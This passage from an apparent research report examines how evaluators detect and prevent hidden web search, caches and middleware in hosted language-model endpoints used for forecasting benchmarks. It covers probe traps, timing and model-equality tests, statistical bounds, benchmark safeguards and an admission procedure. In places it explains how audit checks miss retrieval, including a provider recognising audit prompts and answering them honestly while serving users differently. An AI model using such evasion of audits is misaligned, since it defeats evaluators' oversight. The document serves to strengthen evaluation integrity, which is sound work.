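where f is the share of probes answered correctly, α is the share a model without search would get right, and q is the share it gets right with search on. If f = 0.05, α = 0.02 and q = 0.80, then r = 0.03 / 0.78, or about 3.8%. The estimate assumes that the hidden search is as good as the visible one used to measure q. If it is worse, the true rate is higher.

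### A web address that nobody else knows

The evaluator can also test for software that opens web pages. They create a page at a long random address, don't link to it from anywhere, and put the address in a prompt with a question about the page. If the web server's log records a visit within seconds of sending the prompt, some software fetched the page.

The visitor may be a security scanner that opens every link in a prompt, or a program on the evaluator's own side that generates previews, rather than the model's search tool. To find out whether the page's text reached the model, the evaluator can put a random word on the page and check whether it appears in the answer. Each prompt needs its own address and word, or the evaluator won't know which request caused a visit.

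The trap misses searches that work from an index, because an index can't contain a page that nobody has linked to. To test for those, the evaluator could publish an invented fact on an ordinary public page after the model's release, such as the founding year of a fictional chess club. Once search engines can find the page, the evaluator would ask the endpoint about the club without giving the address. A correct year would be strong evidence of retrieval, though a fact that is harder to guess would be better.

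Neither version shows that the endpoint searches when it gets a forecasting question, because including an address in the prompt makes the software more likely to open that address.

### Response times

Searching takes time, so an endpoint that searches for only some questions should answer those more slowly. The evaluator sends pairs of questions of similar length, one about a settled fact and one about recent news, and compares the response times. They alternate between the two kinds so that busy periods affect both, and limit each answer to one token. Gu and colleagues' audit of prompt caches used the same basic approach.

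A consistent difference shows that the endpoint handles the two kinds of question differently, but not why. A reasoning model may think for longer about recent events because it is unsure, and this can add a lot to the response time. In Ma and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.4 averaged 102 seconds per prediction on its high reasoning setting and 62 seconds on its default setting, with almost the same number of searches.

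Rare searches are nearly impossible to detect by comparing average response times. If a search adds two seconds but runs on only 1% of requests, the average rises by 0.02 seconds. If response times have a standard deviation of two seconds, the evaluator would need about 77,000 requests in each group to make the margin of error as small as the effect. Looking for unusually slow responses would be more efficient, but slow responses have many other causes.

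### Comparing a hosted model with a local copy

If a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are public, an evaluator can run it on their own machine, where it can't search, and compare its answers with the hosted version's. Checking for exact matches doesn't work. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions to several services with the randomness turned off, and the answers never exactly matched those from their local copy. Small differences in hardware and software probably changed the wording.

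Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compared collections of answers. They sampled about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from both versions, then measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they had the same token. The test statistic is

D = S(local, local) + S(hosted, hosted) − 2 × S(local, hosted)

where S is the average similarity between answers to the same prompt. If both versions behave alike, all three averages should be about equal. With an average of 12 matching positions everywhere, D = 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If answers from different versions match at only 10 positions, D = 12 + 12 − 20 = 4. To judge whether 4 is more than chance would produce, the evaluator shuffles all the answers into two random groups many times and recalculates D each time.

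In simulations, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model with a median success rate of 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than $1.

A flagged endpoint differs from the reference, but the test doesn't identify the cause. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one of them was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Hidden retrieval could explain this, since Perplexity is a search company, but so could different sampling settings, since Gao and colleagues noticed that its answers were less varied than the reference answers. Only two of the nine providers disclosed changes that could affect the answers. One was Fireworks AI, which reported using a semantic cache.

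According to *API-TAIL* (2026), false alarms are common because honest providers choose their own sampling settings, default instructions and software, usually without documenting them. A single local copy is therefore a poor standard for all of them. Zhang, Zhang and Qin found the same problem when they compared hosts of the same model. They flagged 14 of 15 pairs and attributed the differences to compression and low-level software.

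The tests are also less reliable when only some answers are affected. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a model's answers with answers from a compressed version, the equality test detected the mixture only about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an endpoint serving only the original model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin did better by asking models for random numbers and strings, since models differ in which ones they tend to produce. When a different model answered 30% of requests, they detected it 85% of the time on average, with 1.7% false alarms, though only for pairs of models that their probes could tell apart well. The number of requests needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share affected, so finding a 1% share would take about 30 times as many as finding a 30% share.

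Hidden retrieval could be easier to detect than compression, because a retrieved result can change an answer completely. But detection only works if the prompts trigger a search. Gao and colleagues mostly asked models to continue paragraphs from Wikipedia, and few systems would run a search in response to that or to a request for a random digit.

A better design would compare the two versions on old events and on events after the model's release. Suppose the local copy gets 71% of the old questions right and the hosted version 70%, but on recent events they score 3% and 22%. Retrieval would explain the hosted version's lead on recent events, since compression or different sampling settings wouldn't give it knowledge of them.

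An evaluator can also use the local copy to check individual answers. *API-TAIL* describes calculating the probability that the local model assigns to each token of the text the endpoint returned. It uses this to detect substituted models, but the same calculation could flag a retrieved name, since the local model might assign it an extremely low probability. A person would still have to check whether the name was news or just an odd mistake.

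Closed models have no public weights, so an evaluator needs a different reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao and colleagues' test to compare three resellers with the official APIs, and found that one reseller's GPT-5 gave significantly different answers on mathematics and science questions. This comparison could also expose a search that a reseller adds, but not one that the official provider runs, since that would affect both sets of answers. According to the same study, passing the test doesn't certify an endpoint, because the result covers only the prompts tested.

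### Checking the model's explanations

The methods above test the endpoint, but an evaluator can also look for leaks in the forecasts themselves. Zhang and colleagues developed Shapley-DCLR to measure leaked reasoning. Their procedure first sorts the claims in a model's explanation by type. Claims that state the outcome, such as "The Court ruled 6–3", or describe its consequences always count as leaked. Definitions and general background never count. For claims about events, measurements and publications, the auditor searches for the earliest date on which anyone could have verified the claim.

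That date can be later than the one in the claim. For example, a basketball player's scoring average for the 2018–19 season became final only in April 2019. If a claim gives only a year, the method assumes 31 December. This catches more leaks but also flags some legitimate claims, because a fact from "2023" may have been public in February. The method would also flag a model that invents an outcome, even though the model had no later information.

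The audit finds leaked content but not where it came from. Zhang and colleagues attribute the leaks that remain after date-limited search to what the model learned about later events in training, but the audit would give the same result if a server had added the information. In their larger test, they could trace leaks to search only by also running the models without it, which an evaluator can't do when the search is hidden.

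An evaluator can narrow down the source of a model's information by elimination. Suppose a forecast mentions a resignation announced on 20 November, but the model was released in August and the news is in neither the prompt nor the evaluator's search log. The information is then unlikely to have come from training or the visible search. That leaves a hidden search, a cache or a lucky guess, and a guess would be implausible if the forecast included a specific detail such as the wording of the resignation letter.

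A clean explanation is much weaker evidence, since a model can use information without mentioning it. Kotawala asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate the mood of the US stock market in particular months, giving only the date. The ratings correlated at 0.74 with actual market returns, but at only 0.02 after Kotawala statistically removed the effect of the returns that the model could recall. The ratings seem to have depended almost entirely on remembered returns, although Kotawala hadn't asked for them.

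### How much a clean result leaves open

Suppose an evaluator sends 300 probes and none of them shows any retrieval. The true retrieval rate could still be above zero. If each probe has the same independent chance r of triggering a retrieval, and the probe always detects one, the chance of n clean results is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

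r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 probes, r is 0.99%. Each configuration in Ma and colleagues' benchmark produced 900 predictions. If each prediction took one call to the endpoint and 1% of calls triggered a retrieval, the evaluator should expect nine retrievals.

| Clean probes | Highest compatible rate | Expected retrievals in 900 calls at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 27 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 9 |
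| 1,000 | 0.30% | 2.7 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.9 |

Nine is an upper limit, and the actual number may well be zero. But the strict claim is false if there is even one leak. Even to lower the limit to one expected retrieval, the evaluator needs about three times as many clean probes as there are calls in the test.

The limit is usually higher than the one in the table. If the probes detect only 60% of retrievals, 300 clean results are compatible with a rate of about 1.7%, or 15 retrievals in 900 calls. A prediction can also take several calls, because the model is called again after it uses the search tool. The configurations in Ma and colleagues' benchmark averaged 1.9 to 4.9 model steps per prediction, so 900 predictions took roughly 1,700 to 4,400 calls. At 0.99% per call, the limit is 17 to 44 retrievals.

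Running more probes won't help if they don't trigger retrieval the way the test questions do. An endpoint that searches only when a question seems to need it might not search for a fictional chess club but might search whenever a prompt mentions an election. The retrieval rate could then be zero on the probes and 10% on the test, and 3,000 clean probes would be no more informative than 300. Cai and colleagues describe a more deliberate version, in which a dishonest provider recognises audit prompts and handles them properly while giving ordinary users a cheaper model.

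The probes should therefore resemble the scored questions. An evaluator can write forecasting questions about events decided after the model's release, put them in the test's template with a prediction cutoff before the outcome, and mix them in with the scored questions. The evaluator should send them from the same account with the same settings throughout the test, in case the provider changes something partway through. Open questions with many possible answers work best, because a model will get some yes-or-no questions right without retrieval, just by forecasting well.

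A hit on one of these probes shows that the endpoint can retrieve later information during the test, but it doesn't show which scored answers that information affected. Even a well-matched probe can miss a retrieval, because the prompt tells the model that the date is before the outcome. A model that has received the result may follow that instruction and leave the result out of its answer.

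## How do existing benchmarks restrict and exclude endpoints?

Because clean probes can't rule out a rare retrieval, evaluators also try to prevent retrieval. They restrict what they can request from an endpoint, and they refuse to test some endpoints. Ma and colleagues give the most explicit rules. The May 2026 version of their paper lists the checks in OracleProto's code and the risks that remain despite them.

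### OracleProto's safeguards

OracleProto gives the model under test one search tool, and the query is the only field the model can fill in. The program calculates the prediction cutoff for each question and adds it to the search after the model has written the query. If the tool also had an end-date field, the model could set it to any date. The program therefore checks the tool definition at startup and stops if it finds a second field.

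Before a request leaves the evaluator's machine, the program checks it for signs of search on the provider's side. It rejects the request if:

- the model's name ends in `:online`, a suffix that turns on web search at OpenRouter
- the request has a `plugins` field, which is another way to turn on search there
- the request offers more than one tool, or a tool with any name other than `web_search`

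The check runs on every request, so it also catches a setting that someone changes halfway through a run. However, the tool shares the name `web_search` with Anthropic's own server-run tool, and a check on the name alone can't distinguish them. A name that no provider uses would be safer.

Search results then go to the content filter, a separate language model that judges one result at a time. It receives the result's title, address, publication date and text, plus the cutoff. Ma and colleagues withhold the question, the answer options, the correct answer and the conversation because they want the filter to judge dates rather than answers.

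A filter that is given the answer to a question can reveal it through which pages it blocks. Chai and colleagues use such a filter, and one of their questions was whether the film *Bugonia* would get an Oscar nomination for Best Picture. The filter blocked a *Variety* article from two days before the announcement because the article correctly predicted the nomination. If *Bugonia* had not been nominated, the filter would presumably have let the same article through, since its prediction would have been wrong. When the filter blocks a page, the model gets a message that access is restricted, so it could in principle infer the answer from these messages.

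But a filter that isn't given the question can also miss results that reveal the answer. In another of Chai and colleagues' examples, a search about a football match returned a result titled "Coventry 2-1 Leicester". If such a result has no date, a filter that isn't told which match the question is about has little basis for removing it.

If OracleProto's filter fails to check a search result, the program removes that result. After a network error or an unreadable verdict, it tries again, and after three attempts it treats the result as leaked. This protects the cutoff but can make a model look worse at using search than it is. For example, if the evaluator enters the wrong access key for the filter, the run continues with every search result removed. The log records the cause of each failure, so the evaluator can find the mistake there.

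Tavily, the search engine behind the tool, can also return a summary of the pages it found. If the filter removes every result, the program deletes the summary too, since it comes from the same pages. As the paper describes the rule, the summary stays if even one result passes the filter, though it may contain information from the removed pages. It would be safer to delete the summary whenever the filter removes any result.

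Finally, the program saves what the provider reports about each response, including its identifier, its service tier and its `system_fingerprint`, a code for the provider's software configuration. It also stores checksums of its own questions, prompts and filter instructions, so that a later reader can tell whether the evaluator changed them. If the fingerprint changes during a test and the checksums don't, the provider has probably changed something, and the evaluator should compare the answers from before and after. But a provider could add a search without changing any of these fields, so unchanged metadata is only weak evidence that no search was added.

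### What these checks miss

All the checks on outgoing requests look for something that shouldn't be there. Several of the endpoints described earlier would pass them:

- `gpt-5-search-api` always searches, but its name doesn't end in `:online` and it needs no plug-in. It was also built for the Chat Completions format, the only one OracleProto uses.
- Tencent's Hunyuan models, before 20 April 2025, could search when the request said nothing about search.
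- Alibaba's gateway can add web results to a request after it has left the evaluator's program.

Under a written rule from Ma and colleagues, the evaluator must mark a model as unsuitable for strict time-masked testing if its endpoint has caches, retrieval middleware or online tools that the request can't turn off, because "any single hidden hop reopens the boundary". Hidden retrieval by the provider is one of five risks they list as remaining after all their safeguards. The other four concern the model's training data, wrong publication dates, old pages with new text, and questions whose wording hints at the result.

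Evaluators can apply this rule only to software they know about. The code enforces a small part of it by rejecting `:online` names and plug-ins, and the rest depends on someone reading the provider's documentation. In a later version of the paper, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that checking requests can't reveal hidden caches or middleware.

### What if the endpoint itself searched?

Three other forecasting projects also control the search tool they supply, but a search run by the endpoint itself would bypass all of these controls. The projects differ in how likely they would be to detect such a search.

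Murphy's system, BLF (Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster), gives the model a search tool and enforces the date limit in that tool. Murphy acknowledges that a model could search "spontaneously", but notes that Gemini and Anthropic models require the developer to opt in to built-in search, which BLF doesn't do. This doesn't cover GPT-5.4, which BLF's experiments also used. Every request also went through OpenRouter, and Google's and Anthropic's documentation can't establish how OpenRouter behaves.

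If one of these endpoints did search, BLF's four defences would not apply. For example, BLF blocks prediction-market pages that could show a question's outcome, but the block wouldn't cover searches run on the provider's servers. The leakage audit would miss these searches too, because it had a second model reread 2,272 saved search results, all from BLF's own tools. The audit's 1.5% leak rate among results that passed the filter would be the same however often the endpoint had searched.

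BLF could expose a hidden search because the model has to write down its probability and the main evidence for and against at each step. A retrieved fact would probably appear in that evidence, and an evaluator could notice that no logged search had returned it. Murphy's audit also scans the model's reasoning for later events, though Murphy cautions that finding none doesn't prove there was no leak.

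BLF's helper models are a less obvious weak point. When the main model requests a page, a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, summarises it. If that model's endpoint searched the web, later information could enter the summary after the content filter had run. OracleProto applies its request checks to its filter model too, and a search by that model would do less damage because the model under test never reads what the filter writes.

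In *AIA Forecaster*, several agents research the same question separately, and each decides when to query an outside search provider. A supervisor agent then reads their reasoning, runs more searches to settle disagreements and produces one forecast. Suppose a hidden search gives the outcome to one of five agents, which answers 0.99 while the others answer 0.30. A plain average would dilute the leak, giving a forecast of about 0.44. But the supervisor reads the leaked fact in that agent's reasoning and may adopt it, so one retrieval could decide the forecast.

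The project's leakage check depends on search records, which is how it found the leaks behind the "mirage" in which gpt-oss-120b seemed to beat the prediction markets. If the leaks had come from the endpoint instead, the records would have looked clean, and the false result might have become the paper's main one. The project's live benchmark, MarketNightly, is much better protected. It uses only markets that are still open, so no search, visible or hidden, can return the outcome.

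Chai and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent reaches the web only through two fixed tools, a search tool and a page reader. Their filter checks what those tools return. If the endpoint ran its own search, the assumption would be false and the results would bypass the filter.

However, they also ran the models without tools, which provides a useful control. Without tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0 out of 100 on the questions that combine several facts and about 1 on the numerical and open-ended ones. With open web access, it scored 18 and 42. If Anthropic's endpoint had been searching on its own for a large share of these questions, the scores without tools should have been well above zero.

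Individual answers support the same conclusion. When GPT-5.4 had open web access, it gave Apple's highest share price on 23 January 2026 as exactly $249.41 in all three trials. With the filter on, it answered $250.90, $250.92 and $252.40. An endpoint with its own search would probably have found the exact figure. However, these are only three trials of one question, and an endpoint that searches only occasionally could still give such answers. Even so, a run without tools is cheap, and any benchmark can include one.

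### An admission procedure

Ma and colleagues' rule has two outcomes, since an endpoint is either suitable or unsuitable. If evaluators required proof that an endpoint adds nothing, they would have to exclude nearly every commercial one. If they accepted the provider's documentation as proof, they would be making a strict claim that they can't support. A third outcome solves this problem:

- Admit: the evaluator can show that nothing outside their control could have added text, for instance because they ran the model on a machine with no internet connection.
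- Admit with a stated caveat: the provider documents that search is off, the evaluator has found no sign of retrieval, and the rest is trust.
- Exclude: the evaluator can't turn search off, can't find out whether it is on, or has found a retrieval they can't explain.

An evaluator could reach one of these outcomes in six steps.

1. Write down exactly what the decision covers: the model version, the host, the request format, the settings and the date. The model's name isn't enough, because the same model can run through several routes.
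2. Find out what the host does when a request doesn't mention search. If search always runs, exclude the endpoint. Do the same if the host offers search but documents neither a default nor a way to turn it off.
3. Turn search off explicitly wherever a setting exists, even if off is the default. Disable response caches and any gateway features that add text, and fix the host. Save each request as it leaves the last piece of software the evaluator controls, because a library or gateway might drop a setting it doesn't recognise.
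4. Run the probes described in the previous section, and run the test's own questions without a search tool. If either reveals an unexplained retrieval, exclude the endpoint and discard any scores it has already produced.
5. Ask who would know if a retrieval had happened. If only the provider would know, the endpoint needs a caveat.
6. Repeat the first five steps for every helper model whose writing reaches the model under test, such as BLF's summariser.

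The third step reverses the logic of OracleProto's request checks. Rejecting requests that contain forbidden fields doesn't stop a search that runs by default, so the program must also reject requests that omit the setting that turns search off.

In a caveat, the evaluator should state what they checked and what readers are taking on trust. For example, a caveat could read: "According to the provider's guide of 3 November, this endpoint searches only on request. We requested no search and found no sign of one in 900 responses or 300 probes. Retrieval that leaves no trace remains possible."

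The evaluator can also report the score with and without suspicious questions, as *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) does in its study of whether AI forecasters make the same mistakes. The study flagged a question as probably leaked if all three of its models gave the correct outcome a probability above 95%. It flagged 154 of 568 questions (27.1%), and the main conclusions held with or without them.

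That rule detects hidden retrieval poorly because it catches easy questions as well as leaked ones and misses a leak that affects only one of the three endpoints. Removing questions that every model got confidently right also makes the average score worse, even if nothing leaked. The rule is more useful for testing whether a conclusion depends on the suspicious questions. The models in that study also had to reply with only a number, which left no reasoning to check for later facts.

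### Three endpoints

The table applies the procedure to three endpoints, first as an evaluator might find them and then after any changes that would help.

| Endpoint | As found | After changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's `gpt-5-search-api` | Exclude | Still exclude |
| Tencent's Hunyuan models before 20 April 2025 | Exclude | Admit with a caveat if every request turns search off |
| Kimi K2.5 through a router that chooses the host | Exclude | Admit with a caveat if the evaluator fixes the host; admit if they run the model themselves, offline |

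Excluding `gpt-5-search-api` is an easy decision because OpenAI offers no way to stop it from searching. To measure how well OpenAI's models forecast, an evaluator can test one through the Responses API without the search tool, and that endpoint would get a caveat. Measuring how well the search model itself forecasts would require questions that are still open.

For Hunyuan, the outcome depended on whether the request set `EnableEnhancement` to false. Evaluators should exclude scores from any program that omitted the setting, even though the model may not have searched on most questions. Token counts could partly confirm that the setting works. If the counts for a few prompts matched the prompts' own length when it was false and rose sharply when it was true, the setting evidently worked for those prompts.

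Anyone can download and host Kimi K2.5, so a router may send different questions to different companies, each with its own caches, default instructions and perhaps search features. Some routers report which host gave each answer, so the evaluator could check the hosts' documentation afterwards and exclude answers from any that fail. Without that report, the evaluator doesn't know whose documentation to check. It is simpler to fix the host in advance and stop the router from switching to another when the first is busy.

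Ma and colleagues used OpenRouter's default routing to compare search with and without a content filter, so their scores would not qualify under this procedure. Their main finding is less vulnerable, because any hosts that searched secretly would presumably have done so in all three conditions, including the one with no search tool. That would have raised the lowest scores the most and narrowed the gaps between conditions. The gaps were large, which suggests that hidden searches were rare or absent.

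### The cost of excluding popular models

Chai and colleagues argue that a filter should block a page when in doubt. In their sample of 150 page visits, about a quarter of the blocked pages were harmless (14 of 55). They accept this because a missed leak does much more harm than a wrongly blocked page. A leak gives the model the answer, so it no longer needs to forecast, whereas a wrongly blocked page usually has substitutes. In the *Bugonia* case, the model ran more searches and found similar predictions from other film publications.

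This argument is much weaker for endpoints, because few have a substitute. Sometimes another company hosts the same model under stricter rules, as Google Cloud does with Claude. But if an evaluator excludes a model's only endpoint, the test cannot evaluate that model.

Evaluators who refused to accept caveats would have to exclude most of the best-known models. Of the 15 models that Ma and colleagues tested, six have public weights: GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 Exp and the 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. The other nine include both Claude models, GPT-5.4 and both Gemini models.

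The remaining scores would still be informative about what language models can do. GPT-OSS 120B, on its default setting, trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by only 1.98 points, and one pass through the 300 questions cost $0.49, compared with $64.74 for Claude. But someone deciding whether to rely on Claude's forecasts needs a score for Claude. If careful benchmarks exclude Claude instead of publishing its score with a caveat, that person may use a score from a careless benchmark that doesn't disclose the problem.

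Exclusion can also penalize providers for disclosing their searches. Tencent listed its search default in a public table, so an evaluator who read the table would have known to turn search off or leave the model out. A provider that ran the same searches without documenting them would have passed. If benchmarks exclude only the providers that disclose their searches, providers have a reason to disclose less. Giving the same caveat to every endpoint for which the provider's word is the only evidence about search reduces what a provider gains by staying silent. It would also give providers a reason to offer evidence, since nothing else would remove the caveat.

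## Can a test avoid trusting the endpoint?

Results from an endpoint need a caveat when only the provider knows what its servers add. An evaluator can avoid the problem by running the model on their own machine, or greatly reduce it by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Several forecasting benchmarks store web pages in advance, which controls the evidence they supply but not what the endpoint fetches. Providers could also offer stronger evidence of what their servers add than a documentation page, and in August 2026 Google announced a trial of hardware that might eventually produce it.

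### Running the model offline

If a model's weights are public, an evaluator can rule out hidden search by running it on a computer with no internet connection. No provider's server handles the request, so S, the text added out of the evaluator's sight, can come only from the evaluator's own software. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, how to keep test questions secret from the companies that own the models. It calls the solution "trivial" for models with public weights, because the evaluator can run everything on their own infrastructure.

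The computer that runs the model can stay offline even if the test includes web search. The model writes a query, and a second computer runs it, filters the results and passes the text back. That search can still leak, but the evaluator has a log of every page the model reads. Helper models, such as the content filter, should run locally too.

Downloaded weights also can't have been trained on data from after their release date, because the file doesn't change afterwards. A provider can update a hosted model without changing its name, but an evaluator can use a checksum to show that a downloaded file hasn't changed.

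The evaluator still has to trust their own setup. For example, software for running models can have its own response cache, which an earlier run with search might have filled. Readers have to trust that the computer was offline, but they can check the result by downloading the same weights and repeating the test.

The method's main drawbacks are that it needs powerful hardware and can't test Claude, GPT or Gemini. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, so running it takes a server with several data-centre GPUs.

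How much this loses depends on the test. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) presents FABENCH, 287 questions with a prediction cutoff of 1 July 2026. It converts Brier scores to an index on which always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Five of the eight models tested scored 57 to 58 with search, and two of those, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, have public weights.

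In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap on 330 questions from early 2026. GPT 5.5 led by a wide margin, while the open-weight models did worse than if they had made no forecasts. Part of the gap came from the software around the models, since the open-weight models improved considerably with better memory tools and instructions on how to forecast.

### Storing the web in advance

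FutureSearch, a forecasting company, built its Bench to the Future (BTF) tests around stored web pages. In the first version, its software saved tens of thousands of pages for each question when the question was written, and the model could search only those pages, so later edits to the live pages can't reveal the outcome.

FutureSim replays three months of events from stored news. The model starts on 24 December 2025 and can read articles published up to that day. It makes forecasts, then calls a function that moves the simulation forward a day and adds that day's articles. It can revise a forecast until the question resolves.

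Goel and colleagues had first tried Brave's search service with a date limit. On the simulated date of 30 January, a model searched for the favourites in the women's downhill at the Winter Olympics. Brave returned a fan wiki page dated 9 January that listed all three medallists from the February race. They solved this by storing the articles in advance.

| Test | Questions | Stored material | What decides the order of search results | How the researchers ran the models |
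|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTF-2 | 1,417 | 16.2 million pages, about 8.7 million of them unique | A live Google search | Commercial APIs |
| FutureSim | 330 | 7.36 million news articles | An index on the researchers' machine | Mostly hosted, through coding tools such as Codex and Claude Code |
| FABENCH, archive only | 287 | About 20.1 million news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles | Word statistics from before the cutoff | Codex for GPT, Claude Code for Claude, the researchers' own software for the rest |

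A stored collection can still leak through the order of its search results. BTF-2's search tool runs a live Google search and drops any page that isn't in the collection. Wang and colleagues point out in the FABENCH paper that later events can therefore affect the ranking, as they did in the search for "wuhan", and that the same query can return different results on different days. FABENCH and FutureSim avoid this by ranking pages with their own software. FutureSim's model for matching queries to articles finished training in mid-2025, so it can't rank an article higher because of what happened in 2026.

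None of this prevents a hosted model from searching elsewhere. Epoch AI's page on the latest version of the benchmark, *BTF-3*, says the model works from a frozen snapshot of the internet, "so the answers cannot be looked up". That is true of the search tool that BTF supplies. But *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models on BTF-2 by calling them through commercial APIs. If one of those endpoints had searched the live web, the model could have read pages outside the snapshot.

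FutureSim also restricts the network. It runs each model's software in a sandbox, an isolated process that can see only certain files and make only certain connections. The sandbox blocks every outside address except those of the model providers, which the software needs to reach the model. It would stop a program inside it from opening a news site, but it can't control the connections made by a provider's servers, whose behaviour the evaluator can't check. Like the evaluators in the previous section, Goel and colleagues had to rely on disabling the search tools to keep the provider's search off.

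The possible leaks are hard to tell apart. Liptay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 appeared to know things about BTF-2's questions that nobody knew when the questions were written in October 2025. The obvious explanation is its training data, which ran to January 2026. But an endpoint that searched the web would have produced the same kind of forecasts, and the stored collection would have looked equally clean.

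FutureSim's results limit how often a hidden search could have helped. Goel and colleagues removed any question that models still couldn't answer in April 2026 with full web access, so a model that searched the live web should have got nearly all the remaining questions right. GPT 5.5 got 24.8% right. This fell to 17.9% when the researchers stopped adding new articles each day, although an endpoint with its own search would hardly have needed those articles.

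As before, h is the share of questions answered with leaked evidence, and b is the accuracy on them. Their product can't exceed the total score, so with b at 0.95,

h ≤ 0.179 / 0.95 ≈ 19%

The true share is probably far lower, since GPT 5.5 must have forecast some events without looking up the outcomes. This is strong evidence against an endpoint that searches whenever a search would help, but weak evidence against one that searches occasionally.

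FABENCH also tested every model without tools, which allows a similar check. The best model scored 55.0 on the index, which corresponds to a Brier score of 0.2025. If its forecasts on the questions where it didn't already know the outcome were at least as good as answering 50% every time, it can have known at most 19% of the outcomes with certainty.

Occasional searches matter more as tests become more precise. Liptay and colleagues report that BTF-2 can detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score. Claude Opus 4.6 had a mean score of 0.131. If it learned the outcomes of about 3% of the questions, or 43 of them, and those questions were of average difficulty, its score would improve by 0.004, which would look like a small but statistically reliable advantage in forecasting skill.

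Running the models on stored pages is fairly cheap. A BTF-2 forecast cost from $0.14 with Grok 4.20 to $0.55 with Claude Opus 4.6, so all 1,417 forecasts with Claude cost about $780. One run of FutureSim cost about $50 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $150 with Qwen3.6 Plus.

The larger drawback of testing on stored pages is that some evidence was never saved. GPT 5.5's forecasts of who would become Nepal's prime minister moved in the same direction as the prediction market, but slightly later. Goel and colleagues attribute the delay to the lack of social media posts in their collection. A model that forecasts badly from stored pages might therefore have done better with the open web.

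Collections also go out of date as newer models' training data extends past the questions. For most leading models, this has already happened with the first BTF questions, which date from 2025. Wildman (2025) anticipated this in *Bench to the Future* and planned to keep adding questions. But BTF's pages have to be saved while each question is still open, so collection must start before anyone knows which models the test will need to cover. FABENCH avoids this problem by using a general news archive and Wikipedia's revision history, which exist for any past date.

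Stored pages and downloaded weights work best together. If an evaluator ran an open-weight model on the same offline machine as FutureSim's articles and search index, the sandbox would no longer need its exception for model providers. The model could not have trained on anything published after its weights were released, could look up only the stored articles, and could receive nothing from an outside server. The evaluator would still have to trust the dates on the articles and the wording of the questions.

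### Asking about events that haven't happened

As Wang and colleagues note, live benchmarks such as ForecastBench and FutureX can't leak outcomes, because their questions are about events that are still undecided. The answer is still a forecast even if the endpoint searches, reuses stored pages or adds standing instructions. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, used this approach for all 104 matches of the tournament.

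The evaluator has to be sure that the event is still undecided, which can be difficult. Goel and colleagues discarded a question about which country a regional health body would review alongside the United States at a measles meeting on 13 April 2026. The body had already named Mexico in January, and GPT-5.5 judged that public reports had made the answer clear even earlier, by 11 November 2025. Asking the question in March as if it were still open would have tested search rather than forecasting.

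A hidden search can still spoil a live test that compares a model with and without search. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.20 without search and 0.15 with it, so search improves the score by 0.05. Now suppose the endpoint secretly searches on 40% of the questions in the run that should have no search, and gets the same benefit from it. That run scores

0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.18

The evaluator would report that search improves the score by only 0.03. In general, if the endpoint searches on a share s of the questions, the measured benefit is (1 − s) times the true benefit. The evaluator could then wrongly conclude that the model already knew most of what it needed, or that the search tool was poor.

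Comparisons between models have the same weakness. If one endpoint searches secretly and another doesn't, the first may win because it retrieved more recent news. The ranking is still right for somebody choosing which endpoint to use for forecasts, but not for a researcher who wants to know which model reasons better from the same evidence.

In a live test, a response cache might return last week's forecast after important news has broken, which would make the model look slow to react. The stale forecast can't reveal the outcome, though it can lower the model's score.

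Besides the wait, the main drawback of live questions is that each one works only once. An evaluator who tests a new model in March has to use different questions from those used in January, so the new model may score higher only because March's questions were easier. Retesting the older models at the same time as the new one solves this problem.

It can also be hard to find enough questions. On BTF-2's 1,417 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Gemini 3.0 Pro by 0.009 in Brier score, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.016. On 104 football matches, if scores varied by a similar amount from question to question, the interval would be about 3.7 times as wide:

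0.007 × √(1,417 / 104) ≈ 0.026

The same 0.009 lead would then have an interval from about −0.017 to 0.035, which is too wide to show which model was better.

### Logs and promises from the provider

A provider could give an evaluator a written statement that, for one account during the test, no search ran, no response cache was on, and the standing instructions stayed the same. It could also hand over a log of every external connection its model servers made. These records would be more useful than general documentation because they would describe the actual test requests.

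Evaluators already use similar agreements to keep their questions confidential. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that contracts and promises not to store prompts have long protected outside evaluators' questions. Adding a clause about search would probably take little effort.

The evaluator would still have to trust the provider's log, which can omit things deliberately or by mistake. A contract gives the provider a reason to check that its statements are true, since a false one could have legal consequences. But the contract covers only the company that signs it, so the evaluator wouldn't learn from it about text that a router or reseller had added on the way.

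### Hardware that reports what it is running

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the company operating the machine can't read it. The processor can also produce a signed report of the software inside, which engineers call attestation. It works roughly as follows:

1. As each layer of software loads, the system calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the software changes.
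2. The processor signs the hashes with a key that depends on secrets built into the chip.
3. The evaluator checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of software they have inspected.
4. If everything matches, the evaluator sends the test questions.

A matching hash proves only that the software hasn't changed. If nobody outside the company has read the code, the evaluator still doesn't know whether it searches the web.

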